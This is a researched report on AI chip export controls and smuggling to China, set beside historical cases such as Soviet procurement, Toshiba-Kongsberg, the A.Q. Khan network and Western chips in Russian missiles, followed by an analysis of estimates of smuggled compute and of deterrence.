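The $160 million figure includes attempted purchases. According to Covering Katy, a local news site, Hsu's company bought or tried to buy that amount from a supplier in North Carolina but paid only $53 million, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China. CyberScoop nevertheless described the whole $160 million as sales to Chinese businesses.

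Prosecutors charged two other men, whose cases had not been tested in court when the government announced them. Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owned a New York technology company, allegedly had workers in American warehouses replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". The export papers then described the chips as generic computer parts. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, allegedly agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China and led discussions about what story might persuade the authorities to release detained equipment.

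Gatekeeper's chips left the United States under a false description, so an officer who opened the right box could find evidence of a crime, and the authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Super Micro's servers, by contrast, allegedly left under an accurate description, bound for the customer named on the order. An inspection at the American border would have found nothing wrong, because the illegal journey began in Southeast Asia.

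### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents AI computing power to other companies. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, or around 136,000 chips, according to customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia reported by Thairath Online. More than half of the chips were from the Blackwell series, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China.

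Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centres, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*.

The claim that the missing chips went to China is only an inference. Some might have been in transit, awaiting installation, or in buildings that Nvidia did not visit. A chip that entered Malaysia and then Indonesia could also appear twice in the customs data. But tens of thousands of chips would need tens of megawatts of power, so a data centre that housed them would be hard to overlook. Tom's Hardware reported that American officials had already noticed that Megaspeed was importing more chips than its disclosed sites could hold. Megaspeed could largely settle the question by giving investigators a list of the chips' serial numbers and locations.

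An earlier sign of trouble came in late 2024, when BIS inspectors visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia servers still sealed in their crates, according to a Tom's Hardware account of a New York Times investigation. A construction delay could explain that, and so could a plan to send the servers elsewhere. Reporters also found two employees in the Singapore office who did not know what the company was doing.

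Ownership may matter even more than the missing chips, because the licence requirement covers companies with a Chinese ultimate parent. Megaspeed began as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors. 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le, and in November 2023 it passed to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, who is now its chief executive. If a Chinese company was still the ultimate parent after that sale, most of the $4.6 billion in purchases probably needed licences, even for chips that never left Malaysia. If Tan's company is the real owner, buying the chips and renting them to Chinese customers was largely lawful at the time.

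Megaspeed's spokesperson has denied that the company has Chinese shareholders and said its services are permitted cloud activity, according to a report republished by MEXC. According to the same report, Megaspeed leases capacity to Alibaba at many of its Southeast Asian sites. Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry.

Commerce Department investigators began examining Megaspeed in 2024, and the case later moved to the Justice Department (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026). The December 2026 indictment appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). However, Megaspeed is not a defendant,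 and the charges do not explain the missing chips. If Shao's companies and a Japanese firm placed orders for Megaspeed, those servers would probably not appear in customs records under Megaspeed's name and could be additional to the 136,000.

### Nvidia's answers

Nvidia at first denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. By December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had acknowledged to members of Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but said the company had not known, according to Gioino (2026) in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*.

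Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He said Nvidia had difficulty controlling the diversion because it probably came from its "customer's customer's customer". He also told lawmakers that week that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. According to Fortune, he said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed because Megaspeed would not open some boxes. The refusal does not prove diversion, but it is worrying given the sealed crates that BIS had found in 2024.

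Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said the main questions were how Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had put national security at risk for profit and why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and Jensen Huang disagree about when Huang learned that the company had blocked Megaspeed. Teter told two House committees under oath that he ordered the block in October 2025 and informed Huang at once, according to Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026). A day earlier, Huang had told the leaders of the same committees that he learned of it "quite a bit later", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). Other accounts say that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no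 sell" list in June 2025, so there may have been two separate steps. If the October block was the first effective step, Nvidia acted about eight months after Super Micro's hold and in the same month that The New York Times published its investigation.

Jensen Huang has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him, which makes the question of what he knew more important. He told the Senate committee that the relationship continued after Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed. Some American officials believe Alice Huang had links to Chinese intelligence. The indictment does not name her or allege that she did anything wrong, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

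### What trade records can show

Prosecutors can subpoena banks and seize phones, but outside researchers have to work from published or purchased records. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (C4ADS, 2026) is a good example of how much they can find that way. It drew on Chinese government records, trade data and corporate filings.

The government records showed Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the suppliers were companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. In the trade data, C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The corporate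 filings led C4ADS to Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners, it concluded, "may have ties" to China.

These totals are far smaller than those in the criminal cases. The 50 shipments C4ADS found over three years average $268,000 each, roughly the cost of one eight-chip server at the price Megaspeed paid per chip. Super Micro employees allegedly helped to divert $510 million in about three weeks, an average of more than $20 million a day, which exceeds the combined value of all 50 shipments.

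C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the documents named explicitly and looked at six months of government records. That is surely right, and the count is also biased towards people who did not hide what they were sending. A search for Nvidia products would miss a shipment labelled as generic computer parts, as in Gatekeeper. The findings are good evidence that chips were still getting through and of which routes some of them took, but a poor basis for estimating how many there were.

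### Warning signs and what the makers could see

Nvidia's claim that it cannot see beyond its first customer is partly convincing. It sells chips to firms such as Super Micro. Super Micro sold servers to Company-1, which allegedly passed them to buyers in China. Nvidia had no contract with those buyers and might never have heard of them. Anyone who lies to a server maker about the end user in effect misleads Nvidia too.

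But Nvidia has sometimes looked beyond its direct customers. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that Nvidia checked Megaspeed's data centres, even though Megaspeed had bought mostly through Inspur's American subsidiary. Teter also testified that Nvidia had blocked several prospective deals involving Super Micro after looking into who would buy the servers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026).

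Megaspeed was also an unusually visible buyer. C4ADS cites press reports that it was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, and it had existed for less than three years. It had recently belonged to a Chinese company and bought through a subsidiary of another Chinese company, which was on the Entity List. In The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, Aaron Bartnick, a technology-security official in the Biden administration, said the company raised "many red flags". Any one of these facts might be innocent, but together they would have justified withholding deliveries until Megaspeed had shown who owned it and where the earlier chips were running.

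Super Micro cannot claim the same distance from the sales, because Company-1 was its own customer and its staff had been worried enough to stop shipments. Its defence is that its executives deceived it, which may well be true. But if the indictment is accurate, the company had let the people responsible for sales influence the checks on sales. It also had a recent reason to distrust customers' promises, because in early 2025 Singapore charged men with giving Super Micro and Dell false assurances about where servers would go. Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* values that case at about $250 million.

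Better due diligence could have been simple. A compliance officer could have phoned the landlord named in Company-1's leases, or asked the local electricity supplier whether the building had enough power for the servers. An auditor chosen by someone outside the sales department would have been harder to distract. A seller can also ask a new customer for a bank record showing where its money comes from, which a firm spending billions that belonged to others might have struggled to provide. These checks would not stop a determined liar, but faking a landlord, a power connection and a source of funds costs much more than forging leases.

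Sellers would also screen customers better if they told each other whom they had refused. Super Micro put Megaspeed on hold at least three months before the earliest reported date for Nvidia's own block, and a customer refused by one supplier can go to another. Companies are wary of sharing this information, partly because the customer may sue. BIS can pass warnings on, and the most important open question about Nvidia is whether BIS warned it about Megaspeed. Gioino reports that a Republican senator has demanded the letters the Commerce Department sent Nvidia. A general belief that some chips end up in China would probably not count as knowledge about any particular sale, but further deliveries after a letter naming Megaspeed would be much harder to explain.

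## Uncovering covert procurement for weapons programmes

An agent who buys for a weapons programme has a government's budget and can wait, unlike the smugglers in the AI chip cases.

The Soviet buying effort of the 1970s and 1980s illustrates this. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), Moscow set aside about half a billion roubles (roughly $1.4 billion) a year in the late 1970s for Western documents and single examples of Western hardware. If its agents failed to get something one year, they could try again the next. Soviet officials often hired foreign traders for the illegal part and met them in Moscow, out of reach of Western police. Many of the intelligence officers who worked abroad posed as trade officials. In 1983, 25 countries expelled 141 Soviet citizens, but officers who are expelled avoid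 prison.

A state also loses little when a front company closes. Richard Mueller, a West German trader who supplied Moscow with computers, once had more than 75 firms in six countries. In Hong Kong, now a major route for electronics bound for Russia, a trader can register a new company within days. In June 2024 BIS put eight Hong Kong addresses on the Entity List because one shell company after another had used them.

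Investigators gain more from learning what the state needs than from tracking the names of its suppliers, because a missile's design changes far more slowly than the names of the firms that buy parts for it.

### The Soviet shopping list

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee in Paris known as CoCom. By 1985 it had 15 members, including Japan and most of NATO. The members agreed on a list of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, and each government enforced it under its own laws.

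For most of the 1970s Western officials did not know how systematically Moscow was working around that list. Weiss's *The Farewell Dossier* describes hints that a few of them noticed, such as a Soviet visitor to Boeing who had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Then in 1981 France told the United States about Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence called "Farewell". Vetrov's job was to evaluate stolen technology, and he had photographed about 4,000 documents on the programme.

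Soviet weapon designers told their ministries what they wanted, and the Military Industrial Commission compiled the requests into a list, giving each a priority and a maximum price. It then assigned each item to the KGB, military intelligence or another collector. One item on the list was an American machine that tested memory chips. The collectors obtained one, and Soviet engineers copied its design. The Soviets estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar saved them about five years of development.

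A separate programme bought equipment in bulk for factories, mostly through hired traders. It obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment in about a decade. The Pentagon identified over 300 firms in more than 30 countries involved in diversions.

Estimates of the success rate differ. The Pentagon report says the collectors wholly or partly met about a third of the requests each year, while Weiss says the KGB's technology branch met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements. Both could be true if the collectors met many requests on the second or third attempt, but neither source explains the difference.

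Vetrov's documents named more than 200 of the branch's officers. Allied governments expelled or exposed about 200 officers and their sources, and the branch's work in Europe collapsed, according to Weiss, who was on President Reagan's National Security Council staff. The documents also showed what the KGB had not yet obtained. Weiss proposed supplying some of those items in altered form so that they would pass inspection and fail later. By his account, doctored chips reached Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline. Weiss thought the plan would work even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then distrust everything they had stolen. He calls it a great success that nobody detected, but it was his own idea, and there is little independent evidence of what it achieved.

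It is also unclear how much the stolen technology helped. In 1985 the Pentagon thought that chipmaking equipment from abroad had cut the Western lead in microelectronics from 10-12 years to 4-6. Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, later put the Soviet lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years. The Pentagon had reason to stress the threat, and the Soviets may not have run their modern production lines well. The Pentagon's report also expected copying to become much slower as chips grew more complex.

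### The Toshiba and Kongsberg machine tools

In the best-known breach of CoCom's rules, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, agreed in 1981 to sell the Soviet Union four computer-controlled milling machines for $17.4 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the controllers and software. Each machine was two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) explains that smoother propellers make submarines quieter and so harder to track. Toshiba Machine later sold four smaller machines for $10.7 million.

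CoCom banned the sale of machine tools that could move along three or more axes independently. The large Toshiba machines had nine, but the company told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a model with two. Kongsberg told its own government that the controllers were for simpler equipment. Both governments approved the exports based on what the sellers had told them.

There are two accounts of how the sale was discovered. In one, an employee of the small Japanese trading firm that had arranged it tried to blackmail the others involved and then wrote to CoCom. In the other, American officials noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and investigated why.

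The Japanese government took a long time to accept the evidence. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's internal journal, says that American officials first raised the matter by mid-1986 and that Tokyo denied it. That December, Tokyo rejected a fuller account, relying on information from Toshiba. It admitted the violation only between May and July 1987, more than three years after the first two machines had started work in Leningrad.

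Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, and tightened its export controls. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. The machines stayed in Leningrad, but these penalties probably made other exporters more careful.

Estimates of the harm to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody could measure it reliably. Toshiba may not have been the only supplier. Norwegian investigators also suspected machine-tool makers in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, and most of the governments concerned ignored their requests for help. If those suspicions were right, Toshiba's machines made less difference than its critics claimed, and much more technology was getting past CoCom's controls than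 they thought.

A related dispute shows why intelligence often does not lead to a penalty. In August 1987 the CIA found strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba Corporation, the parent company, had been sending microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. The Japanese government denied it. A Pentagon official complained that the CIA should publish and brief only what it could prove in court. That standard would rule out most intelligence about secret purchases, because agencies seldom expose a source to win a trial. Congress still imposed sanctions in 1988.

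### The Khan network and Libya

A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist, first built his network to buy equipment for Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. He later used it to sell equipment, mainly gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the isotope that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. A weapons programme needs thousands of centrifuges.

Libya was Khan's most ambitious customer. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) says that Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges of an older type in 1997, along with parts for 200 more, and later ordered 10,000 of a newer type. Libya also obtained about two tonnes of uranium gas, a machine workshop and, in late 2001 or early 2002, documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. The IAEA traced the supply of centrifuge equipment to entities in 13 countries.

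The 10,000 centrifuges would have needed about a million parts, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023). A factory in Malaysia made many of these parts, and its parent company also supplied the car and oil industries. A customs officer inspecting a metal tube from such a factory could have learned very little about its purpose.

Western governments found Khan's network by getting spies into it. By 2000 American intelligence knew that the network's centrifuge technology was on its way to Libya. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) quotes George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explaining that the agency held off because acting too early might catch a few dealers and leave the rest to start again. But the delay allowed Libya to receive the weapon documents, which arrived at least a year after the CIA had learned of the shipments.

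In autumn 2003 the CIA learned that the BBC China, a German-flagged ship bound for Libya, was carrying centrifuge parts. With German and Italian consent, the ship diverted to the Italian port of Taranto in early October. Officials there removed five containers holding thousands of parts, which the cargo documents listed as "used machine parts". The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) records that they missed another container, which reached Libya the following March. Libya, which was cooperating by then, reported the delivery itself.

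Libya's move towards disarmament began seven months before the seizure, when Muammar Qadhafi's son and his intelligence chief approached Britain. Libya wanted to end its isolation, and the United States was about to invade Iraq. But the Libyans refused to let anyone see their sites until a few days after the seizure, when a British officer showed them the evidence and they agreed to a visit by American and British experts. On 19 December Libya publicly renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. *Case Study: Libya*, by the American commission that reviewed intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, calls the seizure a critical factor in that decision.

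It also helped break up the network. The seizure led to a raid in Johannesburg that uncovered a huge system for running Libya's centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in early 2004. But he had been selling since the 1980s, and his earlier customers, Iran and North Korea, already had what they needed to build their own centrifuges.

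Libya was much further from a bomb than American analysts had thought when they said it could have one as early as 2007. Inspectors found the newer centrifuge parts still in their boxes, and Libya had received none of the rotating parts, which are among the hardest to make. The commission blamed analysts for treating purchases as capabilities. This is an easy mistake to make because orders and shipments leave far more evidence than a shortage of good engineers does.

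### What changed after the BBC China

President Bush had announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003, a few months before the seizure. Its members promise to help one another stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* notes that the initiative creates no new legal framework and has no secretariat. To search a ship for such cargo on the high seas, a navy generally still needs permission from the country where the ship is registered.

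The initiative mainly makes permission faster to get. Members practise interdictions together, and the United States has signed agreements with several large ship registries on how to handle boarding requests. Membership grew from 11 states to 116 by December 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, though China has not joined. The initiative's role in the BBC China case is disputed. Stephen Kappes, the CIA officer who led the talks with Libya, told Tobey that it was the reason the ship could be brought into port. John Wolf, the State Department's senior non-proliferation official at the time, later said the operation was separate from the initiative.

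In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which dealt with the countries where Khan had been able to work. It requires every state to have effective controls on exports, transshipment and brokering related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Chatham House explains that the Council could impose this on all states because it had declared proliferation a threat to international peace.

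This filled a gap, because Malaysia had no comprehensive law on strategic exports when the factory was making Libya's parts, and Dubai, where the network repackaged its goods, was lightly regulated. The United Arab Emirates passed an export-control law in 2007 and Malaysia followed in 2010. But a country can have a good law and too few officials to enforce it. The resolution does not define "effective", and the Council committee that oversees it relies largely on governments' reports about themselves.

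### Western chips in Russian missiles

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others banned the export of a wide range of electronics to Russia. Ukraine has since collected a great deal of evidence on how well the ban works, because investigators can open the wreckage of Russian missiles and drones and read the markings on the chips. The date codes can show that a manufacturer made a part after the ban, which rules out old stock.

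*Silicon Lifeline* (2022), a study of 27 Russian weapons and other military systems, found at least 450 kinds of foreign component, most of them from American companies. By early 2024 the Kyiv School of Economics and an international sanctions group had listed about 2,800 foreign components. After a single night of attacks in October 2025, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that 549 drones and missiles had contained 102,785 individual foreign-made parts, or about 187 each.

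Most of these parts are common ones, such as processors, memory chips and voltage regulators of the kind used in cars and washing machines. Manufacturers sell them to distributors, who sell them to smaller distributors, and eventually a trading company in Hong Kong or Turkey ships them to Russia. American officials said in 2024 that about 90 per cent of Russia's imported microelectronics in 2023 had come from China, which does not take part in the ban.

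The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan have responded with a shared list of priority goods, which covers 50 customs codes in four tiers, with four codes for integrated circuits in the top tier. Exporters already put these codes on their customs forms, so a bank or freight company can question a shipment without expertise in missiles. But the top four codes also cover almost every ordinary chip in world trade, so most matches are legitimate shipments. A smuggler can also avoid a match by declaring a different code.

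Trade data suggest that the ban reduced supply but did not come close to stopping it. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia imported $8.8 billion worth of battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10 per cent less than before the sanctions. Because prices had risen, the quantity of goods probably fell by more than that. A 2025 analysis by the Bank of Finland found that Chinese exporters raised their prices for controlled goods sold to Russia by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for other customers.

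If the prices Russia paid had risen by that much on all goods, a 10 per cent fall in spending would mean it was getting about half as many goods. The two studies cover different periods and suppliers, so this is only an illustration. Some of the price increase may also reflect a switch to better products.

The quality of the chips Russia received also fell, at least at first. In October 2022 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the share of defective chips in deliveries from China had risen from 2 per cent to 40 per cent. Russia still expanded its missile production. Published estimates put its output of Kh-101 cruise missiles at 420 in 2023, up from 56 in 2021.

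### Missile parts and AI servers

Russia's success in getting chips says less about AI controls than it may seem to, because the goods are so different.

| | Common components | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About a trillion chips of all kinds a year | Millions a year |
| Price | Often a few dollars or less | About $34,000 each in Megaspeed's imports |
| Makers | Dozens of companies, many factories | A few designers; TSMC makes nearly all |
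| Traceability | Usually a batch and date code | Serial numbers on chips and servers |

A courier could carry the electronics for several missiles in a suitcase, while a large AI data centre needs lorryloads of servers. The data centre's owner also wants software updates and replacement parts, which give the supplier chances to notice where the machines are. But serial numbers only help if someone checks them against the machines, as the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest.

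Missile parts are in one respect easier to investigate than smuggled AI servers, because a country hit by a missile can recover its chips from the wreckage and trace them. Foreign investigators may never get into the building where a smuggled server is kept.

Blocking only some shipments also hinders AI developers more than missile makers. A missile factory needs a fixed set of parts for each missile, and the parts are cheap enough that it can order several times as many as it needs in case some never arrive. An AI company can use almost any number of chips, so every server it fails to get leaves it with less computing power.

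### How to judge whether controls work

Critics of export controls point out that missile wreckage in Ukraine still contains American chips, even though governments said they would cut off Russia's arms industry. CoCom also did not prevent the Soviet Union from getting milling machines, and A. Q. Khan supplied three countries before anyone stopped him.

Defenders reply that controls succeed if they make a weapons programme slower, more expensive or less reliable, even if some goods get through. This is a better standard, because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the controls. A government that can openly order 10,000 centrifuges from a competent manufacturer will get a bomb sooner than one that has to rely on Khan. RUSI reports that some of his goods were so poor that he had to send replacements.

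Almost any outcome can pass this test. If a programme succeeds, a defender of export controls can say that it would have succeeded sooner without them. If it lags or fails, the controls may not be the reason. The Pentagon itself blamed weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy and excessive secrecy for much of the Soviet Union's dependence on the West, so the Soviet lag in computing was not necessarily a victory for CoCom. Similarly, Libya's engineers might have failed even with perfect equipment.

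Officials can avoid much of this problem by saying in advance what they expect to see. The Bank of Finland's comparison is useful because it includes the prices other customers pay for the same goods, which indicate how prices would probably have changed without the controls. If the gap between what Russia pays and what those customers pay closes, the controls are probably losing their effect.

Doubling the price of chips would barely change the cost of a cruise missile. At $10 a chip, the 187 foreign parts in an average Russian weapon would cost less than $2,000, and a cruise missile probably costs more than $1 million. Delays could do much more harm, since one missing part can hold up an otherwise finished missile, but Russia's output suggests that this has not happened often enough to slow production much.

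Cost is a more serious obstacle for AI chips. At the black-market prices Epoch AI reports, a company with a fixed budget gets only half to two-thirds as many chips. A state could cover the difference, as Moscow did for its weapon designers, but this would take billions of dollars. Delay is also a bigger problem. A ten-year-old microcontroller can still steer a missile, but an AI chip that arrives two years late does far less work than newer ones for the same electricity.

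## Estimating how much is caught and whether penalties deter

Prices can show that controls make chips harder to get, but not how many chips are smuggled. To estimate that number, researchers have to start with the detected cases and guess how many went undetected. That guess also affects whether penalties seem likely to deter, since smuggling can still be worth the risk of a large fine if smugglers are rarely caught.

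The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's, based on an April 2026 study. Its central figure is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's AI computing power.

### How Epoch AI reached its estimate

Epoch AI made two estimates of chip smuggling, one where chips leave the lawful supply chain and one where they reach buyers in China.

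For the first, Epoch AI listed the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. These total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases, Super Micro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000), account for nearly nine-tenths of them. Epoch AI then discounted the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It counted between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia did not find at Megaspeed's data centres. It then scaled the result up to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

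Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and Super Micro's customer "Company-1" as separate cases, partly because Megaspeed's reported suppliers were different. The U.S. Department of Justice's December 2026 indictment links the two, so it is less certain that they are separate. If some of the same servers were counted under both names, the total is too high.

For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. American newspapers had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reporters were counting. It assumed that each seller sells about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and allowed for more during the months in 2025 when Chinese companies could not get Nvidia's H20. It then raised the result by about a fifth, because some companies arrange their own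 smuggling. The median estimate was 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

This range is so wide because the number of sellers and the number of chips each one sells are both uncertain. Forty sellers moving 200 chips each would sell 8,000 a year, while 150 sellers moving 12,000 each would sell 1.8 million. Epoch AI's model makes such extremes unlikely by letting each seller's volume vary separately. But much of the evidence on volumes comes from interviews with dealers, who may have exaggerated their sales.

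Epoch AI combined the two estimates by running both calculations many times with random values for each uncertain input, then averaging the results with more weight on the diversion cases. The combined median is 660,000, whereas a weighted average of 530,000 and 700,000 that favoured the first would be below 615,000. The median is higher because both sets of results include some very large totals, which pull it up when the results are averaged.

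Averaging also narrows the range, putting the combined lower limit of 290,000 above that of either calculation. This is reasonable if the two calculations have unrelated errors, which tend to cancel out. But both rely on what reporters and prosecutors happened to find, so a large smuggling channel that neither group noticed would make both too low. The real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range. Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the total exceeds 300,000, which is hard to reconcile with the 5 per cent chance, in its own diversion estimate, that the total is below 180,000.

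### Why the detection rate matters so much

The most important input is the share of smuggling that has been detected, and Epoch AI's median estimate is 25 per cent. With a total of 530,000 H100-equivalents, that implies about 130,000 in detected cases after the discounts. If the 130,000 stays fixed, the total changes with the detection rate roughly as follows.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
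|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 165,000 |

Epoch AI gives two ranges for the detection rate, 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote, and does not explain why. The discrepancy makes little difference, because a rate of 80 per cent instead of 60 lowers the total by only about 55,000, and the two medians are almost identical. An error at the low end would matter far more, because a detection rate of 5 per cent would put the total above 2.6 million.

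Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its guess partly on the rates it cites for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It expects a higher rate than for some other kinds of smuggling because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier deals. That is a good reason to compare chip smuggling with fraud rather than drug smuggling, but American investigators cannot audit a data centre in Shenzhen the way tax authorities can audit the people they suspect.

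With the detection rate held fixed, the estimated total also rises by 100,000 if prosecutors uncover another 25,000 chips. But the discovery could equally mean that investigators are catching a larger share than before.

### How independent the estimates are

Two other public estimates are of a similar size. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. They thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

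Grunewald and Fist drew on press reports and searched three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among sellers who mentioned their stock, those selling servers reported an average of about 1,200 processors and those selling single cards about 400. Taken at face value, the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. Some of the listings were probably fake, as Grunewald and Fist point out, and the largest deals would never appear on a public website.

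Their earlier forecast shows how hard such estimates are to make. In October 2023 they gave even odds that more than 12,500 chips would reach China illegally in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. Their later estimate for the same year was 11 times as high.

The other estimate, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, puts the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. Its 2024 figure is the CNAS one, and its 2025 figure comes from a similar simulation. News of the Super Micro charges alone raised ChinaTalk's 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000.

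Epoch AI's count of sellers and their volumes also follows the CNAS paper. The three estimates agree partly because they share inputs, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be. Epoch AI's list of diversion cases is the main new evidence, but ChinaTalk also used the largest of those cases.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Main source of inputs |
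|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | Press reports and online listings |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | CNAS for 2024; a similar model and new press reports for 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | Alleged diversions; sellers and volumes largely from CNAS |

Much of the remaining difference comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI's median for 2025 is 280,000 chips, about 30 per cent more than ChinaTalk's 216,000. In computing power, the gap is more than 50 per cent, because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell series. ChinaTalk also counted each of the CNAS paper's 140,000 chips as an H100. Epoch AI estimates that about a third were older and much weaker A100s, which would reduce the 2024 figure to around 100,000 H100-equivalents.

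In ChinaTalk's one independent check, a second writer estimated how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and reached almost the same total as the first, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents including chips rented abroad. But smuggled chips are only about a sixth of that total, so the smuggling estimate could be wrong by several hundred thousand H100-equivalents and the two totals would still be close.

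Smugglers have probably moved several hundred thousand H100-equivalents into China. The evidence is too limited to tell whether the number is closer to 300,000 or a million, or whether enforcement is improving from year to year.

### When evasion pays

Game theorists study the choice between obeying and evading a rule as an inspection game. Suppose a smuggler gains *g* from a shipment that gets through and loses *f* from one that the authorities catch, and that the chance of getting caught is *p*. The average result is (1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *f*. This is above zero, so evasion pays, when

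*p* < *g* / (*g* + *f*).

A smuggler with a 25 per cent chance of getting caught succeeds three times for every failure, so the penalty must exceed three times the gain to deter. At 10 per cent, it must exceed nine times the gain.

The formula assumes that a smuggler who gets caught makes nothing from that shipment. If the profits are already out of reach in a foreign bank account, the penalty has to be larger. It must be more than four times the gain if the chance of being caught is 25 per cent, and more than ten times if the chance is 10 per cent.

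In the full game, the inspector also decides how often to inspect. If inspections are expensive and heavier penalties lead the inspector to do fewer of them, cheating may not fall. BIS has less freedom than the inspector in the model because Congress sets its budget. But a government that raises fines in order to spend less on investigators could also fail to reduce cheating.

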